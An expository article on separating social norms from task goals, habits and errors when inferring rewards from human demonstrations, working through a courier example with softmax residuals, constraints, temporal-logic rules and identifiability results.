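# Separating norms from task goals in behaviour learned from demonstrations

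## Task, norm, habit and error in one demonstration

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics and machine learning, an algorithm uses a record of a person performing a task to produce behaviour for a machine. But people performing a task also keep to the norms of those around them, follow habits, indulge personal tastes and make mistakes, and these are not labelled in the record. To separate norms from task goals, an observer who already knows the goal works out how much of the behaviour the goal explains, then looks for norms in what remains.

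Suppose a courier carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. A shortcut across the lawn takes 2 minutes, and curved paths round the left and right of the lawn take 4 minutes each. An observer of many deliveries sees her take the shortcut 10% of the time, the left path 60% and the right path 30%. Her goal is clearly to deliver the parcel quickly, but speed explains little of what she does. She uses the fastest route least, and she takes one of two equally fast paths twice as often as the other.

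### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation fully enough to predict what can happen next. In this example, it consists of where the courier stands and whether she still holds the parcel. An *action* is something she can do in a state. At the gate, she can step onto the lawn, turn left or turn right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Her policy at the gate gives those three actions probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, respectively. A *demonstration* is a record of the states a person was in and the actions they took while doing a task, so each delivery yields one.

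A *reward* is a number that grades each step against some standard. For a courier in a hurry, the natural reward is −1 for each minute of travel. Crossing the lawn then earns −2 in total, and taking each path earns −4. Higher totals are better, so a negative reward acts as a penalty.

Together these make a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of choices made over time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists its five ingredients: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next may depend on the current state and action but not on how the person got there, so a rule such as "return what you borrowed" fits the model only if the state records the borrowing.

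The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9 per minute, the total penalty is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for crossing the lawn and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 for taking a path, so the shortcut saves 1.54 instead of 2. People rarely discount time over a four-minute walk, so γ = 1 suits the courier. Discounting is useful in long or endless tasks, where it keeps the sum of rewards finite.

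### Copying the courier, or inferring what she wants

Suppose the courier's firm wants a robot to take over the round. The direct method is *behavioural cloning*, in which the engineer fits a policy that reproduces the courier's action in each demonstrated state. A robot with a perfect clone of the courier's policy would cross the lawn on one delivery in ten, and at a house with a different garden it would have no examples to follow. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a car that has to cross a city fast. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never reached. Small errors also carry a cloned policy into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples and makes more errors.

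Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. In the city example, the learner infers that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference to streets that don't appear in any demonstration. The inferred reward function is ambiguous, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

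IRL needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Perfect optimisation will not do for the courier. Someone who always took the best route would spread her deliveries 10/60/30 only if all three routes tied exactly, and then the percentages would carry no information about how she ranks them. The usual replacement is the *softmax choice rule*:

P(route) = exp(reward of route / temperature) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all routes

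Better routes get exponentially more probability, but worse ones keep some. The *temperature* sets how noisily the person follows their reward. Near zero, they almost always take the best route, and at very high temperatures they choose almost at random. At temperature 1, a route with one more unit of reward than another is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. This rule is also called Boltzmann rationality. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a method for correcting a robot using the moments when a human takes over the controls, applies the rule both to single actions and to whole trajectories. The two versions agree for the courier because she makes only one real decision, at the gate, and the rest of the walk follows from it.

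### What speed leaves unexplained

The model that separates the goal from everything else is a sum:

total reward = task reward R + residual reward

R is the part of the reward that the observer already knows, here −1 per minute. The *residual reward* is whatever one must add to R to explain the behaviour. The observer can compute the difference in residual reward between two routes from the ratio of their probabilities. The denominator of the softmax rule cancels in this ratio, so at temperature 1 the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference in total reward. Subtracting the difference in R leaves the difference in residual reward.

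For the lawn against the right path, the log ratio is ln(0.10 / 0.30) = −1.10. The lawn's task reward is higher by −2 − (−4) = 2, so the residual is −1.10 − 2 = −3.10. The left and right paths have equal task rewards, so their whole log ratio, ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69, is residual.

| Route | Minutes | Task reward R | Share if only R counted | Observed share | Residual, relative to right path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
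| Lawn | 2 | −2 | 78.7% | 10% | −3.10 |
| Left path | 4 | −4 | 10.7% | 60% | +0.69 |
| Right path | 4 | −4 | 10.7% | 30% | 0 |

R is measured in minutes, so the residual is too. The courier acts as if crossing the lawn took a little over three minutes longer than it does, and as if the left path took about 42 seconds less.

The residuals are given relative to the right path because adding the same constant to all three leaves every probability unchanged, so the observer has to fix one route at zero. The choice of route is arbitrary, but it affects which explanations come to mind. If the left path is fixed at zero instead, the lawn's residual is −3.79 and the right path's is −0.69. The behaviour is identical, but what looked like an attraction to the left now looks like an aversion to the right. An attraction to the left suggests shade or routine, while an aversion to the right might mean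 that the path runs under a bedroom window and considerate couriers avoid it.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) separated task from person by writing the human's total reward as θ* + R, where R changes with the task and θ* stays with the person across tasks. In their driving example, R rewards completing a parallel park, and θ* covers the courtesy of not boxing in neighbouring cars.

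Other researchers also treat the reward as a sum but start from different knowledge. Chen and colleagues have a working robot policy but never learn its reward, and their residual is the gap between that hidden reward and the human's. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) first infers the total reward from demonstrations, then credits as much of it as possible to hand-picked task features and treats the rest as a residual that can move to other tasks. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), Glazer, Navon and colleagues call the unknown part common sense, which includes habits such as saving electricity and shutting cupboard doors.

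In all of these, the residual comes from subtraction, which does not separate norms from whatever else is left over. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their θ* represents a person's safety concerns and general preferences, and their description of someone's working day includes health and financial well-being alongside moral and legal principles. Of these, only the principles are norms. The *norm reward* is the part of the residual that expresses norms, which may be all, some or none of it. For the courier, it is therefore still open whether the −3.10 on the lawn reflects a norm, and whether the +0.69 on the left path reflects a norm, a taste or a habit.

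### What can produce the same numbers

A *norm* is a rule of conduct, such as queueing, that members of a group expect each other to follow and disapprove of each other for breaking. Norms are often unwritten, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes among them how close to stand to someone in conversation. Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people follow a social norm because they think that others follow it and that others believe everyone should. Social norms are therefore conditional, and someone can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by pointing out that nobody else pays. A moral norm, such as the one against killing prisoners, allows no such excuse. If the lawn penalty is a norm, then some group, such as the residents or the other couriers, would object to footprints on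 the grass, and the courier knows it.

A *habit* is a tendency to repeat an action because one has repeated it before, whatever it now achieves. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of people looking both ways before crossing a street even when there is no traffic. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe how habits form when people repeat an action in a specific and stable setting, and can outlast the consequences that first made the action worthwhile. A garden gate that the courier passes every working day is such a setting. She may favour the left path because workmen had closed the right one during her first month on the job.

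A *private taste* is a personal preference that nobody expects others to share. If one passenger always picks the window seat on the bus, another who picks the aisle does nothing wrong. Similarly, someone may take the left path because they prefer its shade.

*Instrumental caution* is behaviour that protects a person's own goals from a risk that the stated reward omits. People shorten their stride on an icy pavement because they do not want to fall, and they would do so even if the street were empty. The courier may avoid the lawn for the same reason, since wet grass is slippery. If she thinks that crossing it carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall that would delay her by 31 minutes, the expected delay is 3.1 minutes, which accounts for the entire lawn penalty. The error is then in the task reward R, and an observer who had included the risk in R would have found almost no penalty left to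 explain.

An *error* is an act the person would take back once they noticed it, like getting off the bus one stop early. The softmax rule allows for random errors through its temperature. Systematic errors are harder to handle because they bias choices in the same direction every time. For example, a courier who wrongly believes that the left path is 42 seconds shorter will produce a residual of +0.69 even if they have no preference for that path.

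A demonstrator may also break a norm deliberately. The courier, who crosses lawns on one delivery in ten, may know the rule and break it when she is late. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a case in which breaches dominate the record. An imaginary shopper can pay 30 dollars for a trinket worth 60 to him, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small cost for time spent in the shop, stealing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A learner that infers its reward from such shoppers learns to steal. The norm against theft still exists, but it is missing from the demonstrations.

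A norm can also shape behaviour that looks nothing like obedience to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who hunted alone in a time of hunger so that they wouldn't have to share the catch. An observer who computed a residual for them would find a strong preference for solitude, but they hunted alone because they accepted the sharing norm enough to avoid situations where it applied.

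These categories are harder to separate in real people. Bicchieri points out that people who have learned a norm mostly follow it automatically, until doing so becomes too burdensome. The courier may avoid the grass without thinking, as she would from habit, and still be following a norm, because others would disapprove if she walked on it. Rules of pure coordination are also borderline cases. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri classes driving on a settled side of the road as a descriptive norm, which people can follow merely because they expect others to, even if nobody thinks they ought to. Couriers who keep left to avoid colliding with couriers coming back would be an example. Whether that counts as a norm under the definition used here depends on whether anyone minds when a newcomer walks on the right.

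None of this shows in the percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms illustrates the general point with toothbrushing, which nearly everyone does in the morning regardless of what they expect of others. Asking for a salary that matches one's education does depend on such expectations, since hardly anyone who expected pay to follow seniority would ask. An account that looked only at behaviour could not tell the habit from the rule of fairness. Arnold and colleagues make the same objection to IRL. A person standing in a line has a reason for being there (a ticket) and also observes a norm about how lines work, and neither is visible in a bare preference for standing there. They conclude that engineers should write ethical and legal principles into a machine explicitly, which seems to go further than their argument requires. The −3.10 is decent evidence that something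 besides speed keeps the courier off the grass, and it gives an observer a place to start asking questions, but the observer cannot tell from it what that something is.

### What should carry over to the next job

Separating the task, norms, habits and errors in the courier's behaviour is useful because jobs change, and some parts of the behaviour should then be kept while others should not. If the robot always worked in this garden on the same terms, the separation would hardly be worth the trouble, and the firm could copy the courier and accept some footprints.

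A robot that always takes the route with the highest total reward crosses the lawn on every delivery if it is given only the task reward, because the lawn scores −2 and each path scores −4. If it is also given the full residual, the lawn scores −5.10, the left path −3.31 and the right path −4, so it takes the left path on every delivery. The robot now stays off the lawn, but it always takes a path that the courier took on only 60% of deliveries.

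Now a landscaper adds a bend to the left path, which makes it half a minute longer. The robot scores it at −4.5 + 0.69 = −3.81, and still prefers it to the right path at −4. If the couriers' lean toward the left path was left over from some old closure, the robot wastes half a minute on each delivery. If it reflected an understanding that couriers keep away from a bedroom window, the robot is right to take the longer path. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the firm cannot tell which one it faces by computing the residual more precisely.

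A goal, by contrast, should apply only to its own task. If the firm's next contract is to carry breakfast trays through the same garden without spilling, −1 per minute is the wrong reward and the engineer replaces it. The rule about the grass still holds, because the people who would object to footprints are still there. Norm rewards are attractive mainly because an engineer can add one to a new task reward and get acceptable behaviour in a job that nobody has demonstrated.

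The machine should usually drop habits, except those that still do some good. Looking both ways on a quiet street is worth keeping because the street will not always be quiet. Whether the machine should keep tastes depends on whom it serves. A robot that carries the courier's own shopping might as well go past the cat, but one that replaces her has no reason to. The machine should also drop errors, if anyone can identify them.

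A robot should recalculate instrumental caution, because the risk depends on the body that takes it. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a machine with different dynamics or capabilities. If the courier kept off the wet lawn only because she was afraid of falling, a tracked robot that cannot slip there can take the shortcut. If she kept off because the residents object, the robot should go round too, since its tracks would probably annoy them more than her shoes.

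## Stating the task reward and the form of the norm

The courier's lawn penalty of 3.10 depends on the unchecked assumption that each minute lowers her reward by exactly one unit. An observer looking for norms has to write down the task reward R before subtracting it, and anything they omit or weight incorrectly ends up in the residual. They also have to choose whether to represent the norm as a number added to R, a limit on what the policy may do, or a written rule about what must happen when.

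### What belongs in R

R should cover what the courier would care about even if nobody expected anything of her: getting the parcel to the door intact, the time and effort this takes, and the risk of hurting herself. A rough test is to imagine the same job on a new estate where nobody lives yet. She would still want to avoid falling, but she would have no reason to worry about footprints. The test is rough because she would bring her habits with her.

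Researchers draw this line in different places. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* ("deontic" means concerning obligation and permission), Scheutz and Little (2025) simulate a supermarket with twelve monitors that flag breaches of norms. These breaches include shoplifting and crowding other shoppers, but also walking into a wall, which people avoid because it hurts.

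Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, built a cleaner case. Their newcomer runs errands in a simulated community, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving, under a rule that nobody tells it. Its reward is

task reward − λ × sanction

The sanction is 1 if the rule forbids the newcomer's last move and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how heavily a sanction counts against the newcomer. Li and colleagues deliberately made their 50 rules arbitrary and left every forbidden move physically possible, so the newcomer has no practical reason to follow a rule except the sanction. Outside a simulation, practical reasons and norms often favour the same behaviour. A hospital porter who walks round a freshly mopped floor may be afraid of slipping, or may not want to annoy the cleaner. If R omits the risk of slipping, the whole detour looks like courtesy towards the cleaner.

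The observer must also get the size of the risk right. On the wet lawn, a one-in-ten chance of a 31-minute delay accounted for the courier's entire penalty. Suppose that is the risk she has in mind. If the observer assumes one in twenty, half of the penalty, 1.55, remains and looks like a norm. If the observer assumes one in five, the expected delay is 6.2 minutes and the residual becomes +3.10, as if she enjoyed walking on grass. An observer who puts enough risk into R can explain away any norm. R should use the risk as the courier sees it, so accident statistics help only if she has a fair idea of them.

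All such errors change the residual by the same amount. The lawn's residual is the logarithm of the ratio between its share and the right path's share, minus the lawn's advantage in R. The shares come from the record, so if the observer overstates the advantage by one unit, the residual comes out one unit too low. Suppose each minute lowers the courier's reward by 0.5, not 1. The lawn's advantage in R is then 1 instead of 2, and the penalty is 2.10 instead of 3.10.

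This norm is stronger when measured in minutes, although it sounds weaker. At 0.5 per minute, 2.10 units equal 4.2 minutes, so a robot using these numbers would cross the lawn only if the way round took more than 6.2 minutes, compared with 5.1 under the original numbers. The residual of 0.69 on the left path does not change, because both paths take 4 minutes whatever the penalty per minute. An error in R does harm only where the options differ in the feature that the observer has given the wrong weight.

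The reward lost per minute of walking is best estimated from choices where no norm seems to apply. If the courier has two ordinary pavements to choose from, one a minute shorter, and takes the shorter one 62% of the time, the softmax rule at temperature 1 gives a loss of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49 per minute. This assumes that the pavements differ only in length, which is a weaker assumption than guessing the loss directly.

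### Inferring the goal and the style together

Sometimes the observer cannot write R down at all. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, a different group from the one behind *MEReQ*, thought it unrealistic for most applications to assume, as Amin and colleagues do, that the learner fully knows each task's reward. They proposed to infer the goal from several people who do the same task in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush the net and others wait for mistakes. Each style gets its own total reward:

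total reward of style i = shared task reward + αᵢ × reward peculiar to style i

Neural networks represent the shared part and each individual part, and the engineer sets the weights αᵢ. The method trains all the networks together and penalises the size of the individual parts.

Without this penalty, the split would be arbitrary, because moving any amount from the shared reward into every peculiar reward would leave each total, and therefore all the behaviour, unchanged. This ambiguity adds to the usual one about each total reward. Chen, Paleja and colleagues resolve it by assuming that experts put the task before their style, so the peculiar rewards should be as small as the demonstrations allow.

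They tested the method on simulated robots. For balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 styles, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard IRL method that learned a single reward from all the demonstrators. For a hopping robot with two styles, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. The comparison somewhat favours the method, since the simulated demonstrators followed a task reward plus a style reward, as the method assumes. Ten people also guided a real robot arm through three table tennis strokes, and after half an hour of training on each stroke the robot could hit 83% of the balls. The table tennis experiment had no true reward to compare with. In all the experiments, the learner knew which style each demonstration showed.

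This method separates what the demonstrators share from what is peculiar to each, which is the wrong division for finding norms. Suppose three couriers all avoid the lawn to the same degree, but one leans to the left path, one to the right and one to neither. The smallest peculiar rewards that fit are the two leans, so the method puts the aversion to grass in the shared reward along with speed and treats it as part of the goal. Members of a group share their norms, so the method tends to hide norms in the task reward. It can still remove private tastes, but an observer who wants the norm has to know enough about the goal to subtract it from the shared reward, which again requires writing down R.

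### Penalties and limits

Once the observer has the task reward R, the simplest form for a norm is another number. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), by Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, starts from the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. It models such rules as *soft constraints*, each with a penalty proportional to the severity of the breach, and the agent weighs the total penalty against its goal. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), also by Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, again writes the total reward as the known task reward minus a residual that is never negative.

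This is the additive reward of the courier example, except that it allows only penalties. The observer can therefore no longer fix the right path at zero and credit the left path with +0.69. The zero has to go to the route with the highest residual, the left path, which makes the penalties 3.79 for the lawn and 0.69 for the right path. The courier's preference for the left path is now treated as an aversion to the right path, although nobody has asked her whether she dislikes it.

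An agent can always trade a penalty off against the task reward. On the grids that Glazier and colleagues used for their tests in 2022, the penalty is 4 for a step up, down or sideways and 50 for a breach, so an agent will commit a breach to avoid a detour of more than 12.5 steps. They point out that the estimated penalties are automatically on the same scale as the task reward. This is convenient if the task reward is right, but any mistake in it carries over to the penalties.

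A *hard constraint* removes the option. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises R while keeping a separate cost within a budget, and a budget of zero means it may never incur the cost. This suits an observer who is unsure about R. A robot that may never cross the lawn does not have to weigh damage to the grass against time, so an error in how R values time cannot send it onto the grass. But a strict ban gives every crossing a probability of zero, so a single crossing in the record contradicts it, and the courier crosses on one delivery in ten. The ban would also keep the robot off the grass when a resident had collapsed on the other side.

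A budget above zero fits the courier's numbers better, since the robot could then cross on up to a tenth of its deliveries. But a robot trying to save time would use up the allowance whether or not anything was urgent. If the courier crosses only when she is running late, the budget reproduces how often she crosses but not why, unless R penalizes a late minute more than an ordinary one.

Whether to treat a penalty as a ban is partly a matter of choice. Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the penalised thing is forbidden, and impose a hard constraint when that probability is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 worked best in their tests. Above 0.7, the learner inferred fewer false constraints but reproduced the demonstrated behaviour less well.

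### Rules about time

Some norms concern the order of events. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for stating them, with operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". One can check a formula against a record of what happened. "Always not on the lawn" is a ban. "Not leaving until paid" states the norm for the shop, which no penalty or ban on places can express, because someone who has paid is allowed at the exit.

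What a penalty must take into account depends on the norm. Li and colleagues divide their rules into four families. The 12 access rules depend only on which square the newcomer enters, so a penalty on squares is enough. The 11 procedure rules can depend on the clock or on the newcomer's past, such as whether it visited a certain zone before sitting down. The 16 coordination rules are queues of various shapes and depend on where everyone else stands. The 11 allocation rules can depend on who has already taken which seat. A penalty can express any of these rules if the state includes the relevant facts.

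Norms can also have exceptions or hold only most of the time. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, imagine a care robot that has to remind someone to take their medication, help them shower and make breakfast, with more reward for finishing sooner. People expect breakfast after the shower on most days, medication after breakfast except on fast days, and not to be hurried over coffee, and the quickest routine may violate these expectations. Makarova and Abbas keep speed in the reward and write the expectations in a probabilistic logic, which can require, for example, that something happen with probability at least 0.9. An algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the rules, though it may find only a local optimum. The engineer writes the rules, so the method provides a way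 to express norms but not to learn them.

A written rule can also cover situations that nobody demonstrated. In an example from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), law-abiding drivers enter a crosswalk only on green and when no pedestrian is near. A classifier trained only on their driving never flags a car that enters on green with a pedestrian on the crosswalk, because no driver in the data did that. The proposed remedy is to add one written rule to the demonstrations.

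### The case against rewards

Daniel Kasenberg, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, of Tufts University, think that rewards are a poor representation of norms in general. Kasenberg and Scheutz give three reasons in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018): ordinary reward functions cannot capture norms with a complicated structure in time, people find them hard to interpret, and they can be hard to transfer to new environments.

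Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, test the point about time with a robot that should care for a patient once the patient consents, stop when the patient withdraws consent, and resume only if the patient consents again. At each step there is a 10% chance of a signal giving consent and a 10% chance of one withdrawing it. The state contains three facts: whether the patient has just consented, whether the patient has just withdrawn consent, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. IRL inferred a reward from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, produced by a program that followed the norm. The resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of memory, since the state does not contain the patient's current wish.

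The example is weaker than it looks, because a robot can keep the norm perfectly using only the three facts in the state. It obeys a signal when there is one and otherwise repeats its previous action. IRL seems to have failed for the narrower reason that it attached rewards only to states. In this problem the next state depends on the robot's current action and on chance, not on the current state. A reward on states therefore makes the same action best everywhere, or makes both equally good, and a robot that always cares, never cares or tosses a coin will be wrong about half the time. A reward for obeying signals, and for repeating the last action when there is no signal, would have solved the problem.

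Still, the general worry remains, because most histories leave no such trace. A porter's position in a corridor does not show that he has borrowed a wheelchair and ought to return it. Designers could add the missing fact to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue convincingly that designers who knew which facts to add would already more or less know the norm, and that if they added the entire history, no state would ever occur twice and the learner could not learn from repetition. Their own method, *norm inference*, adds only the facts that a candidate norm requires. It searches for a short formula in temporal logic that the demonstrator satisfies much better than random behaviour would. It translates each candidate into an automaton, a small machine that processes the record step by step and stores only what the formula needs, and adds the automaton's current condition to the state.

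After that translation, though, the norm is again a number, the *violation cost*. This is the number of steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula, and the agent minimises it much as another agent would maximise a reward. The logic adds memory and a readable statement of the rule. If someone asks a robot why it queued, it can answer "I had to pay before leaving", whereas a table of rewards gives it no comparable explanation.

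Whether a norm transfers to a new environment seems to depend more on the terms it is stated in than on whether it is a numerical penalty or a logical rule. Glazier and colleagues attached penalties to features such as the colour of a square and learned them from 50 demonstrations on one grid. When they reused these penalties on rearranged grids, the learner did better than one that started from scratch. A rule about particular positions transfers poorly even when it is written in logic, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge of the simplest rules their own method learns.

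Kasenberg and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison. They gave a demonstrator a random reward for each square of a 4-by-4 grid and no norms, then applied norm inference to its behaviour. In many cases, a robot that followed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They count this in favour of their method, because it can copy behaviour that no norm produced. But the result is a warning for anyone trying to separate norms from goals, because the method inferred rules for a demonstrator that had none. They do not report a run in which norm inference recovered the consent rule, which they expect would take a long time because searching through formulas is slow.

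Rules also express small penalties poorly. A formula is either true or false of a record, so "never take the right path" is false of a courier who takes it on 30% of deliveries, and no prohibition can express her mild preference for the left. Much ordinary courtesy consists of such mild preferences, such as standing a little further from a stranger than necessary. An engineer limited to rules must either turn a penalty of 0.69 into an absolute prohibition or leave it out, which sets it to zero.

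Kasenberg and Scheutz resolve this by giving each rule a weight. Their algorithm learns the weights from what a demonstrator does when norms conflict, and minimises the weighted sum of the violation costs. But each weight is a penalty for every time step of violation, so a weighted rule amounts to a soft constraint that can depend on what happened earlier. The weighting also assumes that a violation's seriousness is proportional to how long it lasts, even though a theft can take only a second. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves doubt that this assumption holds for real moral norms.

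### Obligations learned in a supermarket

Scheutz and Little went on to learn obligations directly from demonstrations, without subtracting any task reward. If every demonstrator in a given state took the same action, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators took different actions, it treats all of those as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden unless instructed otherwise.

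The test used 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated shopper fetching a basket. Of the 349 floor positions where the learner might have to make a decision, 278 were assigned a single obligatory action, so the learner had little left to work out. It fetched the basket nearly every time from the start, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to become reliable. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm took about 50 hours on the same small task.

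Most of those 278 obligations are probably just steps on a short route to the basket, since the demonstrator earned 1,000 for reaching it and lost 1 for each step. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one available, and that a "forbidden" one may merely be slower. With the courier, the method would instead miss a norm. It would label her route obligatory after her first delivery, but once she had used all three routes, it would label crossing the lawn permitted, because it assumes that demonstrators never break a norm.

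Knowing the task reward R would help the learner separate norms from task goals. When an action is best under R alone, seeing someone take it is hardly any evidence of an obligation. The informative actions are those that lower the demonstrator's task reward. From two complete shopping trips, the learner concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Wanting groceries quickly explains the basket, the food and the exit, but not the payment.

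### Matching the form to the norm

| Norm | Suitable form | How it trades off against the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stand a little further from strangers than you need to | Small penalty | At a fixed rate, which is only as good as R |
| Keep off the lawn unless it is urgent | Soft constraint, with urgency in R | Gives way when the detour costs more than the penalty |
| Never open a customer's parcel | Hard constraint | Never gives way, so errors in R cannot weaken it |
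| Give care from consent until its withdrawal | Rule in temporal logic, or a penalty with the last signal in the state | Not at all if strict, at a price per step if weighted |
| Breakfast after the shower on most days | Rule with a probability | Gives way on a limited share of days |
| A person may linger over coffee | Explicit permission | Limits what the robot may do to save time |

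## Modelling how the demonstrator decides

An observer has to infer the strength of any norm from people's choices, which depend on how people decide as well as on what they want. Every figure for the courier so far assumes that she follows the softmax rule at temperature 1. This is a *demonstrator model*, an assumed link between a person's reward and their actions, including their errors. Other models give different residuals for the same deliveries. If the courier chooses more carelessly than temperature 1 implies, her aversion to the lawn is stronger than 3.10. If she draws each route at random from a bag of ten tickets, with one marked lawn, six marked left and three marked right, the observer can learn nothing about what she wants from her 10/60/30 split.

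### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how much an observer could infer without committing to any demonstrator model. They define a *planner* as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all of a person's good sense, biases and mistakes. They represent a person as a planner plus a reward, and the observer sees only the resulting policy. They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly in every state, so further observation would add nothing.

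The observer still cannot identify the reward, because any reward can produce any policy under some planner. Suppose a second courier takes the left path on every delivery. Her behaviour fits any reward, even one that makes her want to trample grass, because her planner might return "go left" whatever the reward. Knowing the task reward R does not help by itself. It fixes part of her total reward, but the residual can be anything, because some planner would still produce the same behaviour. Asking her does not help either, because her answer is another action that some planner would produce under any reward.

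Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, all of which predict the second courier perfectly:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. She wants nothing and goes left regardless.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action earns most at the next step, with a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for everything else. She loves going left and never makes a mistake.
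- An anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever earns least, with a reward of −1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for everything else. She hates going left and does it every time.

An engineer who believed the indifferent pair would discard every norm as routine, while one who believed the greedy pair would copy every pointless habit as if the demonstrator had wanted it.

The possible damage is large when measured by *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret.

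### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference favours the wrong explanations. In any pair that fits the second courier, running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

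A sensible pair seems to need more, because it has to specify how badly she judges wet grass and how far ahead she plans. Real biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full planner would have to account for why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their own minds, so we cannot tell from her policy which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair needs more, and this is the weaker half of their argument.

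The other half, that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite, is firmer. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, reversing both also fits and adds only a couple of minus signs. For example, "she wants to spare the lawn and acts on it" is about as simple as "she wants to ruin the lawn and always acts against her wishes".

Some obvious fixes also fail. If complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length, the degenerate pairs still have low complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of all situations with the greedy pair in the other half would still meet the requirement. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is a single symbol.

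Their poker example shows what evidence from outside the behaviour might add. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob, who could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, is betting confidently. If Alice wants money and judges by the odds, she calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges his hand by his confidence, she also calls. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Reading the program in Alice's head would show which reward she has if its variables were labelled, but those in human brains are not. Watching her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards would also show this, but only on the further assumption that she plays that hand rationally.

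Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, that observation cannot supply. ("Normative" here refers to standards of rationality, not to social norms.) People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The argument is decisive against an observer who assumes nothing. But nobody watching the courier seriously considers that she might hate everything she does, so the useful question is how little an observer can assume and still infer what she wants.

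### What restores inference, and at what price

Suppose the observer assumes only that the courier takes the best option more often than any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner using the softmax model then infers a reward with the right best policies, even if the person's errors follow a different pattern. The courier takes the left path most often, so she must prefer it to the lawn, even though the lawn is two minutes quicker. Something other than time must therefore favour the left path by at least 2. If the observer also assumes that she takes any better route more often than any worse one, she must prefer the right path to the lawn as well, and the lawn penalty in the running example is at least 2.

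That result is useful and requires very little, but it gives a bound instead of an exact value. A robot could infer that it should go round when crossing the lawn saves two minutes, but not what to do when crossing saves ten. The assumption also excludes strong habits, which can make people's most frequent action one that no longer serves them.

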